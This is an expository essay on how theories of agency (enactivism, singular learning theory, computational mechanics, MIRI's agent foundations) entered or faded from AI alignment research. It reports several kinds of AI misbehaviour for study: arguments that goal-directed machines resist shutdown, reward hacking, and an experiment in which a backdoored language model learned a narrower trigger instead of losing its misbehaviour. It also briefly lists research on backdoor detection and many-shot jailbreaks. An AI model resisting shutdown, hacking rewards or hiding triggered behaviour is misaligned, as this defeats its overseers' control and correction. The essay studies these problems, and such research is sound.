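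Some enactivists don't want to break completely with the free energy principle and have proposed using enactive ideas to narrow it. But Byrnes rejected the principle because it covers everything, and on that point he is closer to the enactivists than to Friston. Someone who had given up on Friston therefore still had reason to look at enactivism.

### What a machine would need

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, applied the theory to robots. They credited Wiener and his colleagues with showing that purposeful behaviour needs feedback, but argued that feedback is not enough. A thermostat uses feedback, but its goal belongs to its designer. The philosopher Hans Jonas had raised the same problem about a torpedo that steers towards its target, asking whether the mechanism is a whole that could have a purpose.

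Adding a motivation module doesn't help, in their view. They discuss a robot with two inputs that its designer calls hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but the names mean something only to people, and the robot would behave the same if someone swapped them. The same objection applies to the reward in RL.

Froese and Ziemke concluded that an enactive AI would need constitutive autonomy (producing and maintaining its own identity) and what Di Paolo calls adaptivity. They wanted better scientific models of living minds, and they accepted that engineers might have no use for either property.

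Barandiaran and Almendros applied a similar test to language models, using three conditions from a 2009 paper that Barandiaran co-wrote. The table compares their two cases with a thermostat.

| Condition | Bacterium | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality: it produces or sustains itself | Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane | A factory makes it | Engineers train it, store it and run it |
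| Normativity: its upkeep makes things good or bad for it | Sugar feeds it and poison harms it | Its owner turns the dial | Its training targets come from other people |
| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of what it does | It regulates its own swimming | It responds to the room | It responds to prompts, though agent software partly changes this |

The last condition distinguishes acting from only benefiting from what others do. When a nurse keeps a patient alive, the patient benefits but the nurse acts. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes he has left himself. They grant that a model with memory, planning and tools partly meets the condition, because it depends less on the latest prompt.

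Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that a model never notices its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to look. Reasoning models now often correct themselves partway through an answer, and coding agents run tests and fix what fails. An enactivist can still argue that this behavior came from training and meets standards set by other people.

They also rule out machine agency less firmly than the table suggests. People have goals that do nothing for their metabolism, such as writing a good philosophy paper. Barandiaran and Almendros explain these goals by saying that a network of habits can sustain itself much as a metabolism does. If habits can support agency, it's less clear why software could never develop the right kind of habits.

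### Making the same things matter

Most enactivist writing about AI is about whether machines have minds, but *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* addresses the alignment problem directly. Its author, Cannon, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, observes that alignment researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals or solve problems, which leaves out the ability to work out what the problem is. A machine that "solves" climate change by killing everyone has solved the wrong problem, and Cannon thinks researchers respond by trying to state the goal better. He counts Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want among these responses, because uncertainty makes a machine cautious but doesn't guarantee that it will come to understand what people want.

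His alternative has four steps:

1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. Beings of a similar kind will therefore have similar values.
4. So people should make AI as similar to themselves as possible, with a body, a social and physical environment, tools that extend its reach, and a precarious life to maintain.

The third step is the weak one, because similarity can give two agents the same kind of goal without giving them a shared one. If two bacteria of the same strain are in a drop of water that holds enough sugar for one, the same things matter to both, but each responds to its own needs and would do better without the other. Cannon partly anticipates this objection, saying that similarity does not guarantee safety, since human beings are very similar and have built nuclear weapons to use on one another.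 He also accepts that an AI much more like a person might lose the advantages of a tireless machine.

He hopes for an AI that at least sees problems as people do. Language models have learned much of this from text, without a body or a metabolism. A current model can explain, for example, why killing everyone is not an acceptable climate policy. The harder question for alignment is whether a system will act on what it knows about people's values, and a shared sense of relevance doesn't settle that.

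### Whether algorithms can only mimic agency

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist who became a philosopher, uses the theory to argue that people should stop worrying about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He sees three differences between organisms and algorithms:

- An organism produces itself and so has goals of its own, while an algorithm gets its goals from people.
- A cell's "software" and "hardware" make each other. Its genes code for the enzymes that read genes, whereas engineers keep a computer's programs separate from its circuits.
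- An organism lives in what Jaeger calls a large world, where most problems are ill-defined. An algorithm lives in a small world, where every problem has a starting state, a target and a definite set of possible steps between them.

He concludes that true AGI is extremely unlikely within the present framework and would more probably come from a biology laboratory. This conclusion combines a claim about what agency is with a forecast of what machines will be able to do, and the evidence bears on each differently.

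The forecast depends on a list of seven abilities that make up general intelligence. Jaeger granted that algorithms could handle reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, but he thought the other four were beyond them and saw no realistic prospect of that changing soon. He also granted that algorithms do well at long mathematical proofs, so the theorems AI systems have proved since then don't count against him.

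| Ability | What AI systems do in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using common sense | They pass tests of it that researchers had designed to be hard for them, as Barandiaran and Almendros report |
| Handling ill-defined situations | They turn loose requests into plans and often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more |
| Creating new representations | Tycho's agents write a program that models an unfamiliar game and revise it when a prediction fails |
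| Setting and adjusting goals | They choose their own sub-goals, but the overall task usually comes from a user |

The forecast was wrong, or at least much too strong, on three of the four. The fourth is partly a matter of definition. If general intelligence requires setting one's own ultimate goals, then a machine that did every job better than any person, but only on request, would not have it. This definition protects Jaeger's conclusion, but the conclusion then implies little about what machines will do.

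The mistake stems partly from his argument that no algorithm can work out what is relevant. An algorithm would need a defined set of options to search, he says, and defining that set already requires knowing what is relevant. In his view, a bacterium escapes this regress because evolution gave it mechanisms for telling food from poison. But training also selects mechanisms by their results, without anyone having to list the relevant features beforehand. An enactivist can answer that evolution selected for the bacterium's survival while training selects for somebody else's purposes, but that difference doesn't determine whether a mechanism can find what is relevant to those purposes.

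Jaeger also conflates a program with the problems it meets. A program's rules can be well-defined even when its surroundings are not. Kennaway's six-legged robot ran on a few dozen simple control loops and crossed ground that nobody had described to it.

Jaeger has not changed his mind since reasoning models appeared. He told Sheffield, in the interview *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, that these too only reproduce patterns. He grants that a program might simulate self-production, but he doubts that the simulation would be alive. He may be right, since a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated chess player can still win a game, and most of the abilities on his list are more like chess, in that a program that simulates the ability has it.

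His claim about agency is easier to defend, because it concerns how to use the word "agency". *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* also reserves full agency for living organisms, and calls much "agentic AI" a facade. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, which many AI systems have. Both sides could agree that a system deleted some files and disagree only about whether to call that an action.

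### Whether the danger requires an agent of this kind

Jaeger points out that machines have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves, but alignment researchers never assumed they did. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it can't play chess when it's off, and Cannon quotes Russell making the same point about a robot that has to fetch coffee. Enactivists derive goals from the need to survive, while Omohundro and Russell argue that almost any goal creates a need to survive. Their argument works equally well if a programmer supplied the goal, so showing that a machine's goals came from outside doesn't weaken it.

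A better enactivist reply would be that a machine to which nothing matters won't pursue anything very hard. There is some evidence for this in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, where language models ranked outcomes consistently but worked no harder for the ones they ranked high. Simply telling the models to try harder did improve their work, as one would expect if their effort came from the people instructing them. This is only mildly reassuring, because an instruction or a training method can then produce enough effort to make a machine dangerous.

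The lack of intrinsic goals could even be a reason to worry. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that simulated agents have no true motivation of their own, and that this predicts problems such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. AI systems do hack their rewards, but alignment researchers already had a simpler explanation, which is that a reward usually leaves out some of what people care about. Telling the two explanations apart would require showing that a system without intrinsic motivation still hacks its reward when the reward leaves nothing out.

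Barandiaran and Almendros think language models are not agents, but they don't draw Jaeger's comforting conclusion. They warn that people who dismiss these models as mere statistics tend to blame most of the risks on hype, and so overlook what the models can do. A system can change the world greatly without being an agent in their sense.

Building AI as enactivists propose would probably make the alignment problem worse. Froese and Ziemke's enactive AI would maintain itself and act against threats to its existence, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown whatever task people gave it. Later work considered empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will sense next, as a possible motivation for such machines. An agent that maximises its influence is close to what alignment researchers fear most.

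Jaeger would rather treat alignment as the problem of fitting powerful tools to human needs through design, regulation and politics. Much of that is sensible, and few alignment researchers would object. But he assumes people can keep control of the tools, and he supports that assumption with the forecast that has done badly.

### The little contact there was

In December 2021 John Wentworth, who had repaired the good regulator theorem earlier that year, published "The Plan", a research agenda that proposed to sort out the field's confusions about agency before trying to solve alignment. A commenter with a background in philosophy applauded this and linked to three papers. The commenter found it odd, however, that nobody mentioned the philosophers of mind and action who had worked on the subject for fifty years.

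The first person to reply said all three papers were behind paywalls. Someone else found that one was free and that copies of another were easy to get. According to the third paper's abstract, an AI built to predict its sensory input as brains do would come to share people's moral motivations. One reader wanted to read the paper in case its argument was right, but suspected "yet another terrible argument made by philosophers". Another objected that such a machine might predict people the way it predicts rocks and streams, or might understand their values perfectly well without caring about them. That objection also applies to Cannon's proposal.

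A longer exchange followed about what philosophy was supposed to contribute. One reader thought that work on human-level AI was progressing with little input from philosophers, and that the useful work on minds was now in neuroscience and computer science. So the field's doubts were much more about relevance than access.

The philosophical commenter was not an enactivist and would probably have rejected enactivism. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein and John McDowell, the commenter argued that any causal explanation of agency either assumes a norm at the start or never arrives at one. The enactivists' attempt to derive norms from metabolism is open to the same objection. The commenter even expected engineers to build artificial agents without any general theory of agency, which gave them little reason to read the literature.

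Alignment researchers did discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of agency. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) presented his idea that people can treat something as an agent when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Like expected utility, this idea describes an agent from the outside, and it applies to machines as easily as to animals. Even so, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the post understated how far the idea falls short of what alignment needs.

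The closest recent contact with ideas like the enactivists' came through Sahil, who has published essays on the Alignment Forum. He argues that human intelligence is closely integrated with the human body, and that a program able to run on any computer lacks this integration. He therefore expects AI systems to have trouble acting in their own interest. *Questioning Computationalism*, a LessWrong post, considers a person whose mind has been copied into a computer without their knowledge. The copy wouldn't know that it now depends on the computer staying cool. The post accepts this as a flaw in some arguments that minds are computations, but points out that someone could tell the copy. Sahil claims that such repairs are difficult but not impossible, so the disagreement is about how long they would take.

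A reader of Sahil's essays questioned his suggestion that misaligned AI is insensitive to context, arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely sensitive to context in pursuing its own goals. Enactivism and alignment research seem to have had little other direct contact between 2024 and 2026, and no alignment researcher appears to have answered Cannon in detail. Enactivism also had an indirect route into the field through artificial life, which has close ties to enactivism and produced one of the newer regulator theorems. But under that theorem, even a doorstop has a trivial model of its surroundings, whether or not anything matters to the doorstop.

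## Two comparison cases: an outside theory that was taken up and an inside theory that faded

Cybernetics, perceptual control theory, active inference and enactivism all reached alignment research from outside, and most of these encounters produced little. Two other cases make it less likely that the field ignores difficult outside theories and prefers its own. From about 2022, alignment researchers took up singular learning theory, an outside theory that relies on algebraic geometry, a demanding branch of pure mathematics. Over the following years, MIRI stopped supporting a theory of agency that its own researchers had built.

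### Why a learner prefers flat solutions

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students spent about twenty years developing singular learning theory (SLT), which describes how a Bayesian learner chooses among a model's possible parameter settings. Standard statistical theory assumes that any change to the parameters changes the model's predictions. Neural networks break this assumption. In a common kind of network, for example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out of it leaves every output unchanged.

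Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, explained what follows from this in a podcast interview with Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Some solutions leave more freedom to change the weights than others do, and a Bayesian learner prefers the ones that leave more. Watanabe's central formula expresses this preference through the free energy of a region of parameter settings:

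F ≈ nL + λ ln n

F is the surprisal of all the data for a learner that averages over the region, and Friston's free energy is a bound on it. The learner gives more probability to regions with lower F. L is the loss per data point at the best setting in the region, n is the number of data points, and λ is the learning coefficient. The term nL measures inaccuracy, and λ ln n measures complexity. In standard theory λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much smaller.

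The coefficient λ describes how fast the range of acceptable settings shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss tightens. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For example, in a model with one weight, w, we can compare a valley where the loss is w² with one where it is w⁴.

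| | Loss w² | Loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with a loss below 1/10,000 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Learning coefficient λ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| λ ln n, with n = 10,000 | 4.6 nats | 2.3 nats |

With 10,000 data points, a learner can hardly distinguish a loss of 1/10,000 from zero. The flatter valley has ten times as many weights with a loss that small. The gap in F is therefore 2.3 nats (the natural logarithm of 10), so the learner gives the flatter valley ten times the probability if the two are equally accurate.

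With enough data, the learner still ends up at a more accurate solution, even if it is more complex. Suppose the floor of the w² valley is lower by 0.001. With 1,000 data points, this advantage is 1 nat and the penalty for extra complexity is 1.7, so the learner ends up in the flatter valley. With 10,000, the advantage is 10 nats and the penalty is 2.3, so it ends up in the w² valley. The switch comes at about 1,900 data points. SLT researchers call this a phase transition, and some alignment researchers hoped that networks acquire new abilities in a similar way.

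### Stages in a small language model

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic network. Theorists are still working out upper limits on it for three-layer networks, as in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). But in 2023 Edmund Lau, Murfet and colleagues devised a way to estimate λ. A program starts from a network's trained weights, changes them at random while pulling them back towards low loss, and records how far the loss rises on average. A small rise indicates a flat valley and a low λ. Lau and colleagues checked the estimates against cases where the exact value is known.

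Jesse Hoogland and colleagues applied this to a language model in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters, small enough to examine closely, and estimated λ for copies of it saved throughout training. The estimates divided training into five stages, which they interpreted by separately testing what the model could do. Early on, the model learned which word fragments tend to follow each other. Later it learned induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After one mention of "Harry Potter", for example, it would expect "Potter" the next time it read "Harry".

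Carroll, one of Hoogland's co-authors, pointed out that the method needs no information about which abilities to look for. That makes the match between the stages and the abilities more impressive. The stages hardly show in the model's loss curve. Filan thought they were slightly visible, and Murfet agreed but said that telling this story from the loss curve alone would have been guesswork.

The experiment supports using the learning coefficient as a measurement more than it supports the formula. The formula describes how a Bayesian learner changes as it sees more data. Hoogland and colleagues trained their model in the usual way, adjusting its weights step by step to reduce the loss. Murfet said that theory does not justify treating the two processes alike. Larger models also lack the sharp transitions that SLT researchers had found in toy models.

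A later experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues comes closer to testing the trade-off. They gave transformers examples of straight-line relationships to continue. A model could memorise the relationships it met in training or learn a general method that works for any of them. Memorising was more accurate on the training relationships, but the estimated λ of the memorising solution grew with their number. Models trained on few relationships memorised them, models trained on many learned the general method, and models in between learned the general method first and then switched to memorising. Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies SLT to alignment, presents this as the trade-off between accuracy and complexity that the formula describes.

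### How the theory found its advocates

Murfet took up SLT before alignment. He had worked on algebraic geometry for decades and wanted to use it to understand deep learning. Then Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was already interested in alignment, emailed him to ask whether SLT was relevant to it. Murfet did not answer the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel wrote again, Murfet said no, because the alignment work he found easiest to follow, by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, seemed far from statistics.

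He changed his mind after reading more about alignment and the rapid progress of AI. He also credited a former student's interest in the subject and his own earlier reading of Norbert Wiener, who he thought had described the control problem much as modern writers do. Cybernetics therefore helped bring a new theory into alignment research, but only by contributing to one mathematician's concern about AI.

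Murfet eventually connected SLT to alignment through an argument by Nate Soares of MIRI that an AI system's capabilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Developers shape behaviour largely by choosing training data. If a network stores patterns that explain much of its data, such as arithmetic, more robustly than it stores the lessons of safety training, those lessons could fail when conditions change. SLT might show how robustly the network stores each pattern. Murfet was applying an outside theory to a problem that alignment researchers already took seriously.

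Interest then grew quickly. In June 2023 Filan attended a week of lectures on the theory, and he recalled that at some point that year it seemed to be all anyone talked about. Timaeus announced its launch in October with a $142,000 grant through Manifund, a funding site. The main backers included Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI and became an adviser to Timaeus. The funding came before Timaeus knew whether anyone could estimate SLT's central quantities at a useful scale, according to its first progress report.

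Some supporters could not judge the mathematics. In 2024 Adam Gleave, an informal adviser who ran another alignment nonprofit, wrote that he did not understand SLT well enough to say whether it would work. He was wary because other elegant theories of neural networks had explained little. But he was impressed by how well the team worked and trusted it to change course if the theory proved unproductive, a patience that Friston's readers had seldom shown.

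### Objections

The best-known criticism came from Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had attended the 2023 lectures. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he argued that SLT does not explain generalisation, a network's success on data it has not seen. A low λ makes the learner more likely to settle on a solution, but that solution could still be wrong.

Suppose a model fits lines through the origin and uses w³ as the slope. Near a slope of 0, the loss behaves like w⁶ and λ is 1/6. Near a slope of 1, λ is 1/2, so learning is biased towards flat lines. If the model uses 1 + w³ as the slope instead, it can draw exactly the same lines, but the two values of λ swap and learning is biased towards a slope of 1. SLT describes both biases correctly, but it doesn't explain why the biases of real networks suit real data so well.

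Skalse illustrated his objection with a 15-parameter model of polynomials, and one reader questioned whether its coefficients had the values his argument needed. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought the criticism was really about a gap between what people want from a theory of deep learning and what SLT currently provides. Neither reply refutes Skalse's objection, but it matters less to someone who uses λ to compare stages of training than to someone who wants to predict how a network will behave in a new situation.

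In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob raised a different problem. Watanabe's formula is exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and the error could be enormous for a large network with finite data. The mathematics also requires valleys to be perfectly flat in the relevant directions. If the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w², then λ is 1/2 with unlimited data, because the w² term matters most very close to zero. With 10,000 data points, the w² term is too small to notice, and the valley behaves as if λ were 1/4. Estimates from real networks may therefore be useful descriptions without being the quantity in Watanabe's theorem.

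The estimates also have practical limits. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that in one small network they stabilized for the whole network and its large components, but not for single directions.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus grew from four people in 2023 to eight by early 2025, and had about $2.5 million for that year. By then it had estimated λ in models with billions of parameters. It acknowledged that this didn't show the method would make AI safer.

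Its record on safety so far is mixed. In 2024 Timaeus asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 for four safety projects and received $80,680, about 12%. Hoogland's closing report of August 2026, in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, describes the projects' outcomes.

| Project proposed in 2024 | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test how a model reaches its answers, as well as whether they are right | Main study unpublished; some ideas went into a paper on compressing networks |
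| Detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off | Not built; other researchers succeeded with a related measure |
| Explain why safety training can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it | A position paper, then further work on steering training |
| Study prompts that use many examples to defeat a model's safeguards | Not done; a paper on related questions |

Other funders, including the UK AI Security Institute, paid for most of the group's work in this period, and priorities changed as the research went on. One line of work led to *Patterning* (2026), which uses λ and related measurements to influence which of several equally accurate solutions a network learns. Other researchers have also taken up the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, covers the learning coefficient, and *Susceptibilities for Neural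 Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) extends the approach to networks trained on measurements of physical systems.

In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit it formed with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. The funder Coefficient Giving committed $108 million and promised another $52 million if hiring and computing needs justify it. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

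That is over a thousand times Timaeus's first grant, but most of it is not for SLT. Resolution plans a range of research, and its founders write that SLT "cannot itself provide the full picture". They expect it to show when to intervene in training, but not which behaviour to aim for. They also say that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale. Even so, SLT has reached the fourth and fifth steps of uptake, with a method that researchers use and a funded programme. None of the outside theories of agency has gone as far on both steps.

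### Belief states inside a transformer

Computational mechanics has a similar history on a smaller scale. James Crutchfield and other physicists developed it from the late 1980s to work out what a system must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. For a process with hidden states, the system must remember a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far.

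Suppose a machine has two hidden modes and prints 0s and 1s. It prints a 1 with probability 0.9 in mode A and 0.2 in mode B, and after each symbol it switches modes with probability 0.1. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the machine is in mode A should be 75% confident after seeing a 1 and 85% confident after seeing another. With three modes, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each symbol moves the point, and for some machines the possible points form a fractal.

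In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer represents these beliefs. They trained one to predict the next symbol from such a machine with three hidden states, without any information about the states. They then recorded the network's internal activity after many sequences and looked for a linear map from the activity to the triangle. The mapped activity formed the fractal, much as the theory had predicted. For another process, the network also had distinct representations of beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol but differ about later ones.

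This result is close to what alignment researchers had wanted from the good regulator theorem. Wentworth's repair of the theorem covered only ideal regulators, whereas Shai and colleagues found posterior probabilities in a real network by inspecting it. But their test required knowing the hidden process in advance, and nobody has a comparable description of the process behind human language. The result doesn't show that a large language model contains an equally neat representation of the world.

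Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers founded a research group, Simplex, to continue the work. In its launch announcement, Resolution says Simplex is scaling up in 2026 and lists computational mechanics among the theories it wants to combine with SLT.

### MIRI's theory of agents inside the world

The inside theory began with a problem that Soares and Fallenstein had identified in 2014, that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI used the term "embedded agency" for the problems that follow from this. Such an agent is smaller than its surroundings, so it can't hold a complete model of them. It has to reason about itself and about any improved version it might build, and its parts may work against each other. Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, addresses part of this. Ordinary probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows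 from what it already believes, so it must assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that the billionth digit of π is 7. A reasoner who hasn't done the calculation should assign about 10%. A logical inductor sets such probabilities like prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described the goal of this work as "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI didn't expect the work to tell engineers how to build a safe machine. His example of deconfusion was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse a student now. He admitted that for the moment people had to judge such progress mostly by abstract argument rather than demonstrations. He also wrote that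 MIRI had needed new staff to match its research taste extremely closely, and a theory that only people with the right taste can evaluate is hard to defend to anyone else.

### How support for it shrank

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research alongside agent foundations, one that involved more programming. It aimed to find an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks, so that people could understand the resulting systems from the start. MIRI kept most of this work private. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed", a judgment that applied only to the newer work and not to agent foundations. The same update praised new theory, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, an attempt to do without the fixed boundary between agent and environment. MIRI called the picture it wanted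 to replace the "cybernetic agent model".

MIRI had enough money at that stage but thought it was short of time. It expected to spend more than $7.4 million in 2020, about fifty times Timaeus's first budget, and Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving) had given it $4.38 million that year. MIRI said in the update that the research was moving too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive.

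Language models increased that pressure and also gave other researchers something to experiment on. In 2014 no AI system could discuss a plan or follow an open-ended instruction, so anyone who wanted to study deception by a machine had to do it theoretically. By 2023 a researcher could train a deceptive model and study its behaviour. At MIRI in 2020, for example, Hubinger was comparing proposals for safe AI by argument and by computational complexity. In 2024 he and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained a language model to misbehave when it saw a trigger, and then tried to remove the behaviour. Training the model on examples that provoked the misbehaviour instead taught it to respond to a more specific trigger. Resolution's founders now complain that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

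MIRI made policy and communications its priorities instead of joining the experimenters. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected and made them more pessimistic. In the strategy update that set these priorities, MIRI (2024) said that the whole alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become steadily less hopeful that such work would produce significant results in time.

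The rapid progress that drew other researchers to experiments also convinced MIRI's leaders that too little time was left for theory. MIRI never announced that the theory was wrong or that experiments had replaced it, so someone who expected powerful AI to take another fifty years could agree with all of MIRI's statements and still fund agent foundations.

The effect on the researchers was abrupt. In August 2024 Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for over a month and had not secured a grant, and he asked readers for donations. He added that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that he thought this had slowed the work considerably.

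MIRI's support for the theory faded, as did the expectation that it would be the main route to safe AI, but the theory did not disappear. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that its sister project had hired Alex Appel, who had worked on Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents. Resolution lists agent foundations among its interests. One MIRI employee, commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the team's work a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

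### Difficult notation, measurements and insiders

SLT's uptake suggests that hard notation alone doesn't stop alignment researchers from adopting a theory. Few of them know algebraic geometry, but they didn't have to learn it because they could attend lectures, read Carroll's summaries, or run a shared software library that estimates λ. Jamii had looked for that kind of help with Friston's theory and found little. The mathematics of free energy is easier than Watanabe's, so having a usable tool probably mattered more than the difficulty of the notation.

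Measurements on real networks help explain why SLT lasted, but not why people first backed it, because Timaeus got its first grant before it knew whether the measurements would work at scale. At most, the backers were responding to the prospect of measurements and to two or three persistent people. If Gietelink Oldenziel had given up after one unanswered email, the theory might still have reached the field through someone else, but probably later. Timing also helped, because Timaeus started within a year of ChatGPT's release, when many people wanted to know how language models worked internally.

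MIRI's theory lost support even though its sponsors had helped to found the field. SLT came from outside, but it had Hubinger's backing and a problem borrowed from Soares, so its success can't be credited to merit alone. The two cases therefore show only that a theory with excellent connections can still lose support, and they are poor evidence that personal connections don't matter.

A more basic flaw in the comparison is that SLT is not a theory of agency. It describes how networks learn, whereas MIRI's theory and the four outside traditions describe what it is to have goals and act on them. Researchers can already estimate λ for a trained network, but no comparable procedure estimates how embedded an agent is or whether anything matters to it. Alignment researchers were also most receptive to the part of active inference that addressed language models directly. Computational mechanics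 is the closest to a fair test, because belief states belong to a theory of agents as well as to a theory of prediction. Alignment researchers took notice of it once Shai and colleagues had found a belief state in a transformer.

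## People, money and meeting places

Singular learning theory entered alignment research partly because Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to a mathematician again after getting no answer. At least one supporter of active inference thinks the field's social habits also explain why other theories did less well.

In the discussion of *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a post from April 2023, a commenter who did research on agency was surprised at how little people in AI safety discussed the closed loop between acting and sensing, which the commenter thought every agent needs. Someone who appears to be Jan Kulveit, whose ideas the post mostly set out, replied that the field was small and "sort of bad in absorbing knowledge from elsewhere". He suggested that this was due to founder effects, in which the interests of a group's first members keep shaping it after it has grown,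 and to the incentives on platforms like LessWrong.

This was a guess by someone who wanted the field to use active inference. But other people have collected evidence on the field's size, its contacts with neighbouring fields and what gets rewarded on its forums.

### How small the field was

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers at AI conferences, counted 34 papers on AI safety in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers. The count rose to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, the year of Kulveit's post, then to 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. AI safety is a broader category than alignment, but the growth is large enough that the field's size can't explain much about what researchers ignore today. Its smaller size could still explain a good deal about the years when most of the arguments over perceptual control theory and free energy took place.

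Much early alignment work did not appear in conference papers. About half the people in a 2022 survey called the Alignment Forum their main outlet, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) collected alignment writing from both papers and forums and used a program to group the texts by similarity, without preset categories, into five clusters. The field was growing quickly, with several subfields developing side by side, but it had few prolific authors. These few wrote so much of what everyone else read that their tastes had a large influence, so founder effects were at least plausible in 2022.

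*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how such effects could persist. It examines how the community forms and passes on its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career on the community's advice, and later reads safety papers on the same forums while building language models at a company. Such a student would learn which questions the community considers important before encountering any other theory of agents.

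This account is weak because it would also fit many healthy fields, such as physics, where students learn what matters from physicists. Ahmed and colleagues don't compare AI safety with another field, so they can't show that it absorbs fewer outside ideas than others. They also treat it as one community with shared values, whereas *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found more disagreement in 17 interviews with experts than outsiders might expect. Their paper also appeared in a critical setting, an issue of the journal First Monday about AI and power. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the editors' view that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology seem to limit what computer scientists can publish.

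A LessWrong user posted the opening of Ahmed and colleagues' paper. One reader found it hard to get through and couldn't find the main point, and the user explained that someone else had written it.

### Neighbours who rarely work together

Two recent studies put numbers on the field's contacts, though only with AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased decisions.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among people with more than one paper. Of the collaborations, 83.1% were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been about half. The links between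 the fields depended on a few well-connected people. Without the 400 most connected authors, the share of collaborations inside one field rose to 90.7%.

The 83.1% figure probably makes the divide look sharper than it is. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own field. Those two figures are exactly consistent with the 83.1% if every author in the calculation belongs to one field or the other. So Roytburg and Miller apparently either left out authors whose work matched both sets or assigned each of them to one field.

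*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked at the content of papers instead of who wrote them. It used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how directly each one engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. It found that 95.4% of the papers were disengaged and only 59 were attempts to bridge the fields.

That is less damning than it sounds, because most papers in any specialty are about one narrow problem and have no reason to discuss a neighbouring field. A fair test would need the same figure for two other neighbouring fields. Among the few papers that did engage with the other side, those from safety were less likely than those from ethics to attack it and more likely to coexist with it or try to bridge the gap.

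Neither study counted links to cybernetics or active inference. But alignment and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, even though they study the same AI systems and publish at some of the same conferences. So it is not very surprising that alignment researchers seldom work with people who study living cells or muscle control.

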